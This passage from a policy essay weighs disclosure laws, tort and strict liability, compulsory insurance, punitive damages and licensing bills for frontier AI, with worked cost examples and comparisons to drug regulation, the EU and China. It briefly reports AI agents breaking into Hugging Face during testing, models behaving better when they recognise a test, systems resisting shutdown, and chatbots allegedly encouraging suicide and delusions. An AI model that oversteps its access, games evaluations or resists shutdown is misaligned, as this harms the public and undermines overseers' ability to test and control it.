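The objection about secrecy is more serious. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals "a roadmap". He also acknowledged a commercial motive. If faster rivals would make the race more dangerous, as most of the race models predict, some secrecy serves the public as well as the company.

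Companies can keep information secret from competitors and still show it to the government. Under SB 53, a company may remove trade secrets and security details from the documents it has to publish, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years, so a court could see it later. METR's study was voluntary, so Anthropic set its own terms. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the whole report. Governments leak too, and a regulator's files on every leading developer would attract spies, so only a few people must be able to read them.

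Critics also fear that disclosure will become a formality. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that SB 53 requires little more of a company than to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Because the law punishes developers for breaking their own frameworks, they have a reason to write vague ones.

Singer and colleagues defend the approach as a way out of a dilemma. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and gives officials evidence to check them and write better laws later. On that view, some paperwork is worthwhile as long as somebody reads it and legislators act on it. Singer and colleagues also want California to strengthen outside evaluation, collect enough information about serious incidents and prepare for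 AI that automates its own research.

California will have a chance to do so in January 2027, when the Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations on the law's definitions are due. The department must consider which models and developers the law should cover, but it is not required to review the definition of a critical safety incident. That definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, and closing the gap will probably take a new bill.

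## Making companies pay for the harm they cause

SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, however serious the consequences. A company found liable in court, by contrast, must compensate the people it injured, so the amount it owes grows with the harm. Economists value this because it makes the company pay costs that would otherwise fall on others.

The lone developer's $2 billion release had a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. If the developer expected to pay for all of that harm, the release would cost it $5 billion on average, and it would hold the model back until it was safer. Officials would not have to estimate the risk or prescribe tests, because the company would have a strong financial incentive to assess the risk and test the model well itself.

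Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, thinks AI policy should rely mainly on tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators take over. How well Weil's approach would work depends largely on whether victims can prove their case and whether the company can pay.

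### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose criminals use a model to shut down a chain of hospitals, and the hospitals sue the developer. What they must prove depends on the rule that the court applies:

| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the hospitals would need |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the loss | A precaution that a careful developer would have taken and that would have stopped the attack |
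| Product liability | A defect in a product caused the loss | A flaw in the model's design or a missing warning, and a court that accepts the model as a product |
| Strict liability for dangerous activities | The activity caused the loss | Evidence that the attackers used this model and that it made the difference |

To prove negligence, the hospitals have to find out how the developer trained and tested the model. A court can order the developer to hand over its records, but the hospitals must then pay experts to understand them.

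Negligence law would also leave a gap even if every victim with a good case won. American judges often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which it is careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average. Three more months of testing would cost the developer $1 billion and prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm, so skipping it would be negligent. But once the developer has done the testing, it owes nothing if the attack happens anyway. It releases the model and earns the remaining $1 billion, while the 0.5% risk that is left imposes $2.5 billion of expected harm on everyone else.

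Strict liability closes this gap because the developer pays no matter how careful it was. Its expected bill after testing would be $2.5 billion, more than its profit, so it would wait. Courts already apply this rule to activities that stay dangerous even when done carefully, such as blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI belongs in the same category. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

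### What the courts have decided so far

Most of the suits so far concern people who died or came to harm after long conversations with a chatbot. In one of the earliest, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes the Character.AI chatbots, over the suicide of her teenage son. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, including one for wrongful death, and rejected the company's free-speech defence "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025).

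Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling settled. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reads it as treating the chatbot as a product, because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the defence side, calls the question open. The parties settled before trial, so no higher court will resolve the question in that case.

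Courts have usually regarded software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), and OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a service in its filings. If judges agree, the families suing the company lose their product-liability claims and have to prove carelessness instead.

Twelve of those families' cases are now before one San Francisco court, which coordinated them in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight. Five of these concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, and four rely on negligence per se, which treats breaking a statute as carelessness. The statute is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide.

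OpenAI's main defense is that something else caused the harm. In the case of Adam Raine, who was 16, it blamed his "misuse" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, it argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In litigation over a mass shooting in Canada, it has told a court that it doesn't have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's threats.

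This argument has some merit, since a person in a crisis has many influences and a killer can also find useful facts in a library book. But unlike a book, a chatbot replies to its user, and the company running it can keep logs that let a jury read what it said and when. Pollution victims rarely have evidence that good. Developers whose models anyone can download keep no such logs, so people harmed by those models will find causation much harder to prove.

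One wrongful death lawsuit uses OpenAI's own rules to argue that the company could have taken a precaution. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly drew up a schedule for stopping her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents' lawyers point out that OpenAI's public rulebook for its models does not let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, while its limits on medical advice are weaker. They argue that if the company could build a hard limit for publishers, it could have built one for patients.

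The cases closest to the hospital example involve harm to people who were not the chatbot's users. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that a federal judge let both suits continue in April 2026, because whether the chatbot caused her death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his. The ruling was procedural and did not decide who was to blame.

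State attorneys general have avoided the problem of causation by suing OpenAI mainly for misleading the public about how safe ChatGPT is. A state can try to prove this from the company's statements and internal records, without showing that a particular conversation led to a particular death. Florida sued in June 2026, eight more states followed on 14 October, and Oregon joined them on 17 November, asking for at least $2.035 billion. Oregon's attorney general said that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

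The states' October complaints also cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research as one of the things that gave the company a false appearance of safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Although nobody could enforce the pledge, a court may still make OpenAI pay for having made it.

California's suit over the attack on Hugging Face goes further, because it concerns the danger of testing powerful models rather than anything a customer bought. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order safer practices and make the company give up any profits from risky practices. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state is also seeking $2,500 per violation. If each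 of the 80 incidents the attorney general mentioned counted as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000, so the order to change and the lost profits matter far more. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found.

None of the death and injury suits against OpenAI seems to have reached a verdict by early December 2026, but chatbot companies have already changed their products. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued, and Character.AI stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots that autumn. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in many of the complaints, from its consumer app, though it has not said the lawsuits were the reason.

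Pressure also came from reporters and legislators, who were asking the same questions as the plaintiffs, and Oregon complains that the teenage version's safeguards are easy to bypass. Still, the sequence of events suggests that the prospect of liability can lead a company to change a product years before a judgment, at least when the victims are identifiable and their parents have lawyers.

### When the harm is larger than the company

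Damages can deter a company from causing a catastrophe, even though people often object that they come too late, because a company that expects to pay will weigh the cost beforehand. The obstacle is that the company may not be able to pay.

Suppose the developer has $100 billion to lose. If the attack happens, its victims can take the $100 billion and no more, so its expected liability is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The release earns $2 billion, so it still pays. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because part of any judgment against it would be worthless. The calculation takes the smaller of two figures:

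- Expected liability = *p* × (the harm or the company's assets, whichever is less)

With only $100 billion to lose, the developer will release the model at any risk below 2%, although society breaks even at 0.4%. It will also skip the three months of testing, because testing would now save it only $500 million. And it has no reason to limit the damage of an attack that would ruin it anyway, because it loses $100 billion whether the attack causes $100 billion of harm or $500 billion.

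The largest developers have more than that. Anthropic's cash reserves alone exceeded $100 billion in mid-2026, and its shares are worth far more. But a company whose model had just disabled a power grid couldn't sell new shares at their earlier price. Its suppliers would also compete with the victims for its remaining money, and Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon more than its entire cash reserve. A small developer with a dangerous model would run out of money to pay victims much sooner.

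Other industries have the same problem, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence of it in environmental law. One study it cites, by the economist Judson Boomhower, looked at what happened after Texas required oil and gas producers to carry insurance. Small firms did less environmental damage and produced less, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some of the small firms had apparently been viable only because they could go bankrupt and leave others to deal with the damage.

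### Insurance the company must buy

Compulsory insurance makes a company pay in advance for the risk of harm that it could not afford to compensate afterward. An insurer that covered the full $500 billion would charge $5 billion for the 1% risk, plus its own costs, so the release would no longer be worthwhile for the company. If the company halved the risk through testing, the premium would fall by $2.5 billion. The law has to require the policy, because no company would choose to pay $5 billion to insure against a loss that would cost it only $1 billion.

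An insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the model, because it would lose money if it were too lenient. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, insurers often price AI policies by simulating how frequently the system goes wrong, which amounts to an audit.

But nobody sells such a policy. The same article reports that Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, covers AI errors up to $50 million, so it would take 10,000 such policies to reach $500 billion. George Lewin-Smith, who runs an AI insurer, said the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

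Ordinary insurers are moving to exclude AI harms from their policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI, and many leading insurers have applied to use them. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes a broader exclusion, written by the insurer Berkley, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". Courts may narrow such clauses because they read ambiguous wording against the insurer, and a broad definition of AI could include predictive text.

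These exclusions fall mainly on the businesses that use AI. If a hospital's AI agent misreads a chart, the hospital's insurance may no longer cover the patient's claim. Large customers can demand contracts that make the developer cover such losses, which shifts the cost back to the company that makes the safety decisions. A small clinic has less bargaining power and will probably bear the loss itself.

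Governments have stepped in before when private insurers could not cover a risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and, if any one of them has a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. The law caps what they owe beyond that. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) treats this as a precedent for AI. A shared fund would help when AI companies are racing each other, because each developer would have a financial stake in how well its rivals test their models.

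*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers according to the risk they create. Some industry officials already want a government backstop, but without a charge, taxpayers would pay the $400 billion that the developer couldn't, and the release would be as profitable as before. Setting the charge would be hard because no official has a reliable figure for *p* either. The paper also concedes that governments could not pay the damages from an existential disaster.

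### Charging for the disaster that did not happen

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes that when a company causes a smaller accident and can still pay, courts should be able to add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for the catastrophe it could have caused. He reasons that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could be compensated.

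Suppose the same release also carries a 10% chance of a smaller attack that closes one chain of hospitals and does $200 million of harm. The large attack would leave $400 billion of harm unpaid, and at a 1% chance, that averages $4 billion. To collect this $4 billion on average through the smaller attack, a court would have to add $40 billion to the damages for it.

| Event | Chance | What the company pays | Expected cost |
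|---|---|---|---|
| Large attack | 1% | $100bn | $1bn |
| Smaller attack, compensation | 10% | $0.2bn | $0.02bn |
| Smaller attack, punitive damages | 10% | $40bn | $4bn |
| Total | | | $5.02bn |

The total equals the full expected harm of both attacks, so the developer has as much reason to be careful as if it could pay for all the harm. It withholds the model without a catastrophe having to happen first.

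The scheme works only if smaller accidents are likely enough that the company can pay the punitive damages when one happens. If the smaller attack had only a 2% chance, the damages would have to be $200 billion, more than the $100 billion the company has to lose, and it would be judgment-proof again. The scheme works here only when the chance is at least about 4%.

A company could also defeat the purpose by preventing only the smaller accidents. Suppose an inexpensive filter stops attacks on single hospital chains but does nothing about the large attack. The developer's expected bill drops from $5.02 billion to $1 billion, the release becomes profitable, and the public loses the warning that smaller accidents would have given. Weil acknowledges this problem in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He answers that the formula should give most weight to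 accidents whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The filter would then save the company little, because the accidents it prevents would account for little of the charge. A jury would have to work out which accidents should get the most weight.

American constitutional law may be a bigger barrier. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and $40 billion is 200 times the hospitals' loss. At nine times, the punitive damages would be $1.8 billion, the developer's total expected bill would be about $1.2 billion, and the release would still be profitable. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* raises this objection and adds that juries' guesses about disasters that never happened would give companies a very noisy signal. A statute that fixed the formula in advance would give a clearer signal, though the courts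 might still strike it down.

By February 2026 Weil was combining the three remedies. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would defend strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risks no insurer will take. The combination is more plausible than any one remedy alone, because if insurers or a shared fund covered the first few hundred billion dollars, juries would have far less to estimate.

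### California's attempt in SB 1047

The nearest any American state came to writing AI liability into law was SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of SB 53 that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and its concern was "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Its author, Scott Wiener, weakened it considerably on the way through the legislature:

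| | As the Senate passed it, May 2024 | As the legislature passed it, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | Give "reasonable assurance" that the model will not cause critical harm | Take "reasonable care" to avoid an unreasonable risk of it |
| False safety statements | Risk of prosecution for perjury | No perjury clause |
| Large fines | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
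| Oversight | A new state division for frontier models | A board within an existing agency |

The final version was close to ordinary negligence, except that the attorney general would bring the claim. It gave victims no new right to sue and left their existing rights alone. One provision was aimed at companies that couldn't pay a judgment. It directed courts to disregard any corporate structure that a developer had set up to escape liability, such as putting its most dangerous model in a subsidiary with no money.

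OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI argued that it would drive companies out of California and that the federal government should set such rules. Developers of open models objected to being held responsible for what others did with a model after downloading it. The objection has some merit, because a developer can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, and the August version of the bill shifted responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying one. But developers choose to give up control when they release a model, and strict liability would have made them consider the possible harm before doing so.

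Anthropic objected to the early version because it wanted the state to penalise companies for the catastrophes they caused rather than regulate their precautions beforehand. After the August changes, it wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Because of the $100 billion limit, a penalty imposed only after a catastrophe is weakest when the harm is greatest.

Newsom also vetoed the bill because it selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in a risky setting. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models. Strict liability would address that complaint better than SB 1047 did, because it would apply regardless of a model's size.

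### Untraceable harms, useful products and small firms

Some harms will never lead to a lawsuit. If an AI assistant makes millions of people slightly worse at thinking for themselves, none of them can show a court what they lost. Other harms have a victim, but nobody can tell which company is responsible, as when attackers used one of five similar models.

Courts have dealt before with harm that can't be traced to a particular company. In 1980 the California Supreme Court let women who had developed cancer because their mothers took the drug DES sue its manufacturers without proving which one had made the pills, and divided the damages by market share. Unlike those pills, AI models differ from one another, so a careful developer with a fifth of the market could fairly object to paying a fifth of the damages for an attack that its safeguards would have stopped.

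Too much liability can also prevent releases that would benefit society. If customers gain an extra $4 billion from the release, society is better off with it, but none of that gain reaches the developer. Under full strict liability, the developer compares its own $2 billion gain with $5 billion in liability and withholds the model.

Lawsuits drove several American vaccine makers out of the market in the 1980s. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a levy on each dose, that pays injured children without proof of fault. A similar fund could suit an AI system for diagnosing rare diseases, because most of the benefit goes to patients and the harms fall on individuals and can be insured. It would be a poor fit for a model that might help someone attack a power grid, because a flat levy gives developers no reason to be more careful than their competitors.

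Heavy liability may also favour the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers and the premiums. The Texas evidence supports this, since production moved to bigger firms, but those firms did less damage. Whether such a shift is good depends on which small firms leave. Insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, as Weil proposes, would cost a start-up with a harmless model very little. A start-up whose model could help shut down hospitals would pay a great deal. If it couldn't afford to insure the public against that harm, the main reason not to release the model would be the danger, rather than competition from larger companies.

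## Requiring government permission to train or release a model

Licensing keeps a dangerous model off the market directly, whereas compulsory insurance would do so only by making the model too expensive to release. Under a licensing rule, nobody may train or release certain models without a regulator's permission, and a company that goes ahead without it breaks the law even if the model never hurts anyone.

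OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but American policymakers turned to published safety frameworks, which leave the release decision with the developer. In 2025, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Interest in such requirements grew after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. By early December, members of Congress had produced several more bills and drafts, but none had become law.

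### From application to appeal

A licensing law must first define who needs permission. Legislators usually count the computing operations used in training, because a developer can estimate them before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold California uses. Its heavier duties apply only to "very large" developers, which have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A laboratory that spent $10 billion on training but had no revenue would escape those duties, although its model could be just as dangerous.

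A company applying for permission to train a model can show a regulator only its plans, such as how it will protect the weights and which results would make it stop, because there is no model to test yet. Once the model exists, testers can check whether it will help make a nerve agent or break out of a closed network.

The regulator also needs a standard for granting permission. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer must have reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The lone developer's risky $2 billion release would fail this test if the company's profit were the only benefit, but pass if customers gained another $4 billion. The regulator would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, relying mostly on the applicant's own evidence for the benefits. A fixed limit, such as no meaningful help with biological weapons, is easier to apply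 but leaves out what the public loses when a regulator refuses permission.

Company staff, private assessors or government employees can run the tests. Company staff know the model best and gain the most if it passes. Government testers don't share that interest, but an agency may struggle to hire people with enough skill.

The most important choice is what happens if the regulator does nothing. Under a true licence, the company can't release a model until it persuades the regulator to approve it. Several American proposals instead let the company release the model unless an official shows that it is dangerous, so an overworked agency may fail to block dangerous models.

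The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

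Appeals matter because tests sometimes flag safe models. Suppose a regulator examines 100 models. Ten carry the 1% risk of disaster and would each leave society $3 billion worse off on average. The other 90 are safe and worth $2 billion each. The tests catch 8 of the dangerous models but also flag 18 safe ones. Blocking the 8 saves $24 billion. If the 18 wrong refusals are permanent, they cost $36 billion, and society would be better off without the regulator. If quick appeals reduce each wrong refusal to a three-month delay costing $1 billion, the total cost is $18 billion and licensing is worthwhile.

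### What permission adds to disclosure and liability

A regulator that can refuse permission can hold back a model even if the developer could never pay for the disaster it might cause. Liability depends on the company being able to pay, and disclosure depends on somebody reacting to a bad report.

A licence also binds rivals equally. Three months' testing cost the developer $3 billion instead of $1 billion because customers left for a rival during the delay. If the rival has to run the same tests, those customers have no better alternative, and the cost falls back to about $1 billion. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made this argument in October, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

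A licence can weaken the other checks if a company may use it as a defence in court. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one proposed federal framework, relies on liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, to give the other duties consequences. A regulator will miss some dangers, and a developer that knew about one of them should still have to pay for the harm it causes.

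### How medicines get permission

Drug regulation shows how much depends on whether a company may sell its product when the regulator does nothing. Under a 1938 American law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the end of 1961 doctors abroad had linked the drug to severe birth defects. These eventually affected more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States, because one official had persisted. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that no new drug could be sold until the FDA approved it.

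A company tests a drug on a few dozen people, then on up to several hundred patients, then usually on several hundred to 3,000. A bad result at any stage can end the trial while few people are at risk. The FDA normally aims to decide whether to approve a drug within ten months of accepting the application, or six for urgent drugs, and it can withdraw approval later.

The drug approval system made patients wait longer for some useful medicines. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, though others have blamed part of the fall on a shortage of promising ideas. The system also misses some dangerous drugs. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks.

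Drug approval is a poor template for AI in several ways. The FDA approves a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. A trial with 3,000 patients gives a fair estimate of a side effect that hits one person in a hundred, but no trial can measure a 1% chance of one disaster that would hit everybody. Unlike a drug, a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. An AI trial can also cause an accident itself, as OpenAI's did in July. And a ten-month review would take longer than many models remain their company's best product.

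The widening trial is the idea that carries over most easily. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, economists at MIT, gave it a theoretical basis in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, a new technology raises productivity in many sectors but may turn out to allow disastrous misuse, and some sectors can't abandon it once they adopt it. Society learns about the danger over time, and the best path is to adopt the technology slowly at first and usually faster later.

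An invented example shows why delaying full release can be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI agent has a hidden flaw. If it does, each month of use has a 30% chance of exposing the flaw, which would do $500 billion of damage if the whole economy is using the agents and $50 billion if only a tenth is. Releasing them everywhere at once carries an expected harm of $50 billion. Limiting them to a tenth of the economy for six months before full release, and withdrawing them if the flaw appears, cuts that to about $10 billion. If no flaw appears in those six months, the chance that there is one falls to about 1.3%. The delay gives up nine tenths of six months' benefits, so it is worthwhile if full use would bring less than about $7 billion a month.

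Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption. Their argument assumes that limited use reveals the danger, but it would not if a model behaves well until millions of copies are running, or if criminals haven't yet tried to misuse it.

Anthropic voluntarily went through such a stage when it restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview for two months. A licence could make the stages compulsory and let the regulator decide when a model moves to the next one.

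### What Congress has proposed

Three of the American proposals would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act is narrower, and the superintelligence bill would prohibit a whole class of systems.

| Proposal | What the government could do | When | Lead sponsors |
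|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Block dangerous models | On finding a severe danger | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
| MONITOR Act | Refuse permission to release | Before release | Adam Schiff (Democrat) |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Test models, set safety standards, block releases, limit the pace of progress | Before internal or outside use | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
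| AI Kill Switch Act | Order a slowdown or shutdown | After a serious incident | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Prohibit superintelligence and pause advanced development | Until a federal agency exists, for the pause | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) |

Only the MONITOR Act would create a full licensing requirement, since nobody could release a covered model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does through its voluntary examinations. Private verification organisations would carry out the assessments, as under the FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three.

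The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before even the company's own staff use them. It is also the first bill that deals directly with the speed of progress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could make a developer set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep a specified level of human oversight. Anthropic announced no specific response when it met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but under this draft CAISI could require one. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different SAFE AI Act.)

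The draft's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would begin in September 2028. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, and the AI Kill Switch Act gives them 90.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A covered incident must also happen outside structured testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Lieu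 and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered that attack, because it began inside a test of an unreleased model.

The scope of the superintelligence bill's ban depends on its definition of superintelligence. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists several of the bill's criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If one criterion were enough, the ban could already cover existing models, since AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face. If a model had to meet all of them, a company might not know it had built a banned system until the system resisted being switched off. In September, WLRN's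 *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quoted a summary with a broader test, matching or exceeding human cognitive performance, which is no easier to measure.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Her framework, which isn't yet a bill, borrows from the supervision of national banks. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewed every ten years, and its high-risk systems would need federal approval before release, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). A charter lets a regulator look at who sits on the board and how the company treats its safety staff, which the regulator can't learn by testing a model. But having Congress vote on each charter would encourage large companies to lobby for their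 own.

The penalties in some of these bills are much larger than California's. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day under the July FRONTIER text and $20 million under the AI Kill Switch Act. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so it could afford either fine. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for willful violations would probably worry executives more.

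None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September Senate draft that would have overridden state AI laws. The first version of Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican sponsors, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. She rewrote it to displace only weaker state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not signed on to the changes.

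That leaves the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as the proposals in the table with a Republican lead sponsor. Republican support matters because President Trump prefers what AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) calls "self-policing", and he could veto a bill. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone is present, so even a united party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Any bill that this Congress doesn't pass before it ends on 3 January must start again.

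### Permission in Europe and China

The European Union lets companies train and release models without advance permission. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold, though it may argue that the model is an exception. It can then release the model as long as it meets its duties. If the Commission later finds a serious risk, it can ask the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it, and can fine a company that doesn't comply. The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding, and can challenge decisions in the EU's courts. Because release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, this system places almost no burden on safe models, but the Commission may not examine a dangerous one until millions of people are using it.

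China comes closer to licensing chatbots. Rules in force since August 2023 require anyone offering the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion to complete a security assessment and file the system with the authorities. This is formally a filing, but in practice a company waits for officials to accept it before launch. A 2024 technical standard sets the pass marks. In one test, a company samples at least 1,000 questions from a bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and answer nearly all of the harmless ones, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

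The Chinese system shows that a government can test hundreds of models before release without stopping an industry. It also shows that a government can use this power to restrict political speech, since the first of the 31 risks is content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The rules exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public, so a company could run a dangerous system internally without filing anything.

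### Whether a regulator could do the job

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, doubt that the United States is ready for licensing. They argue that a regulator would have to decide which systems to cover and what counts as safe before anyone had agreed on how to measure safety. It would also have to hire experts whom companies pay far more. The cost of a licence could protect the largest companies from new competitors. A rule aimed at one harm could also make another worse. For example, testing for bias can require a company to collect more personal data. They would rather the government start by collecting reports of harm, so that officials know what they are regulating.

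CAISI is short of staff. Its appropriation is $15 million, according to a June document in which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) proposed raising it to $100 million a year. Anthropic's sales bring in $15 million in about two hours. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that a pre-release check would constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI has the capacity to keep pace with every frontier release.

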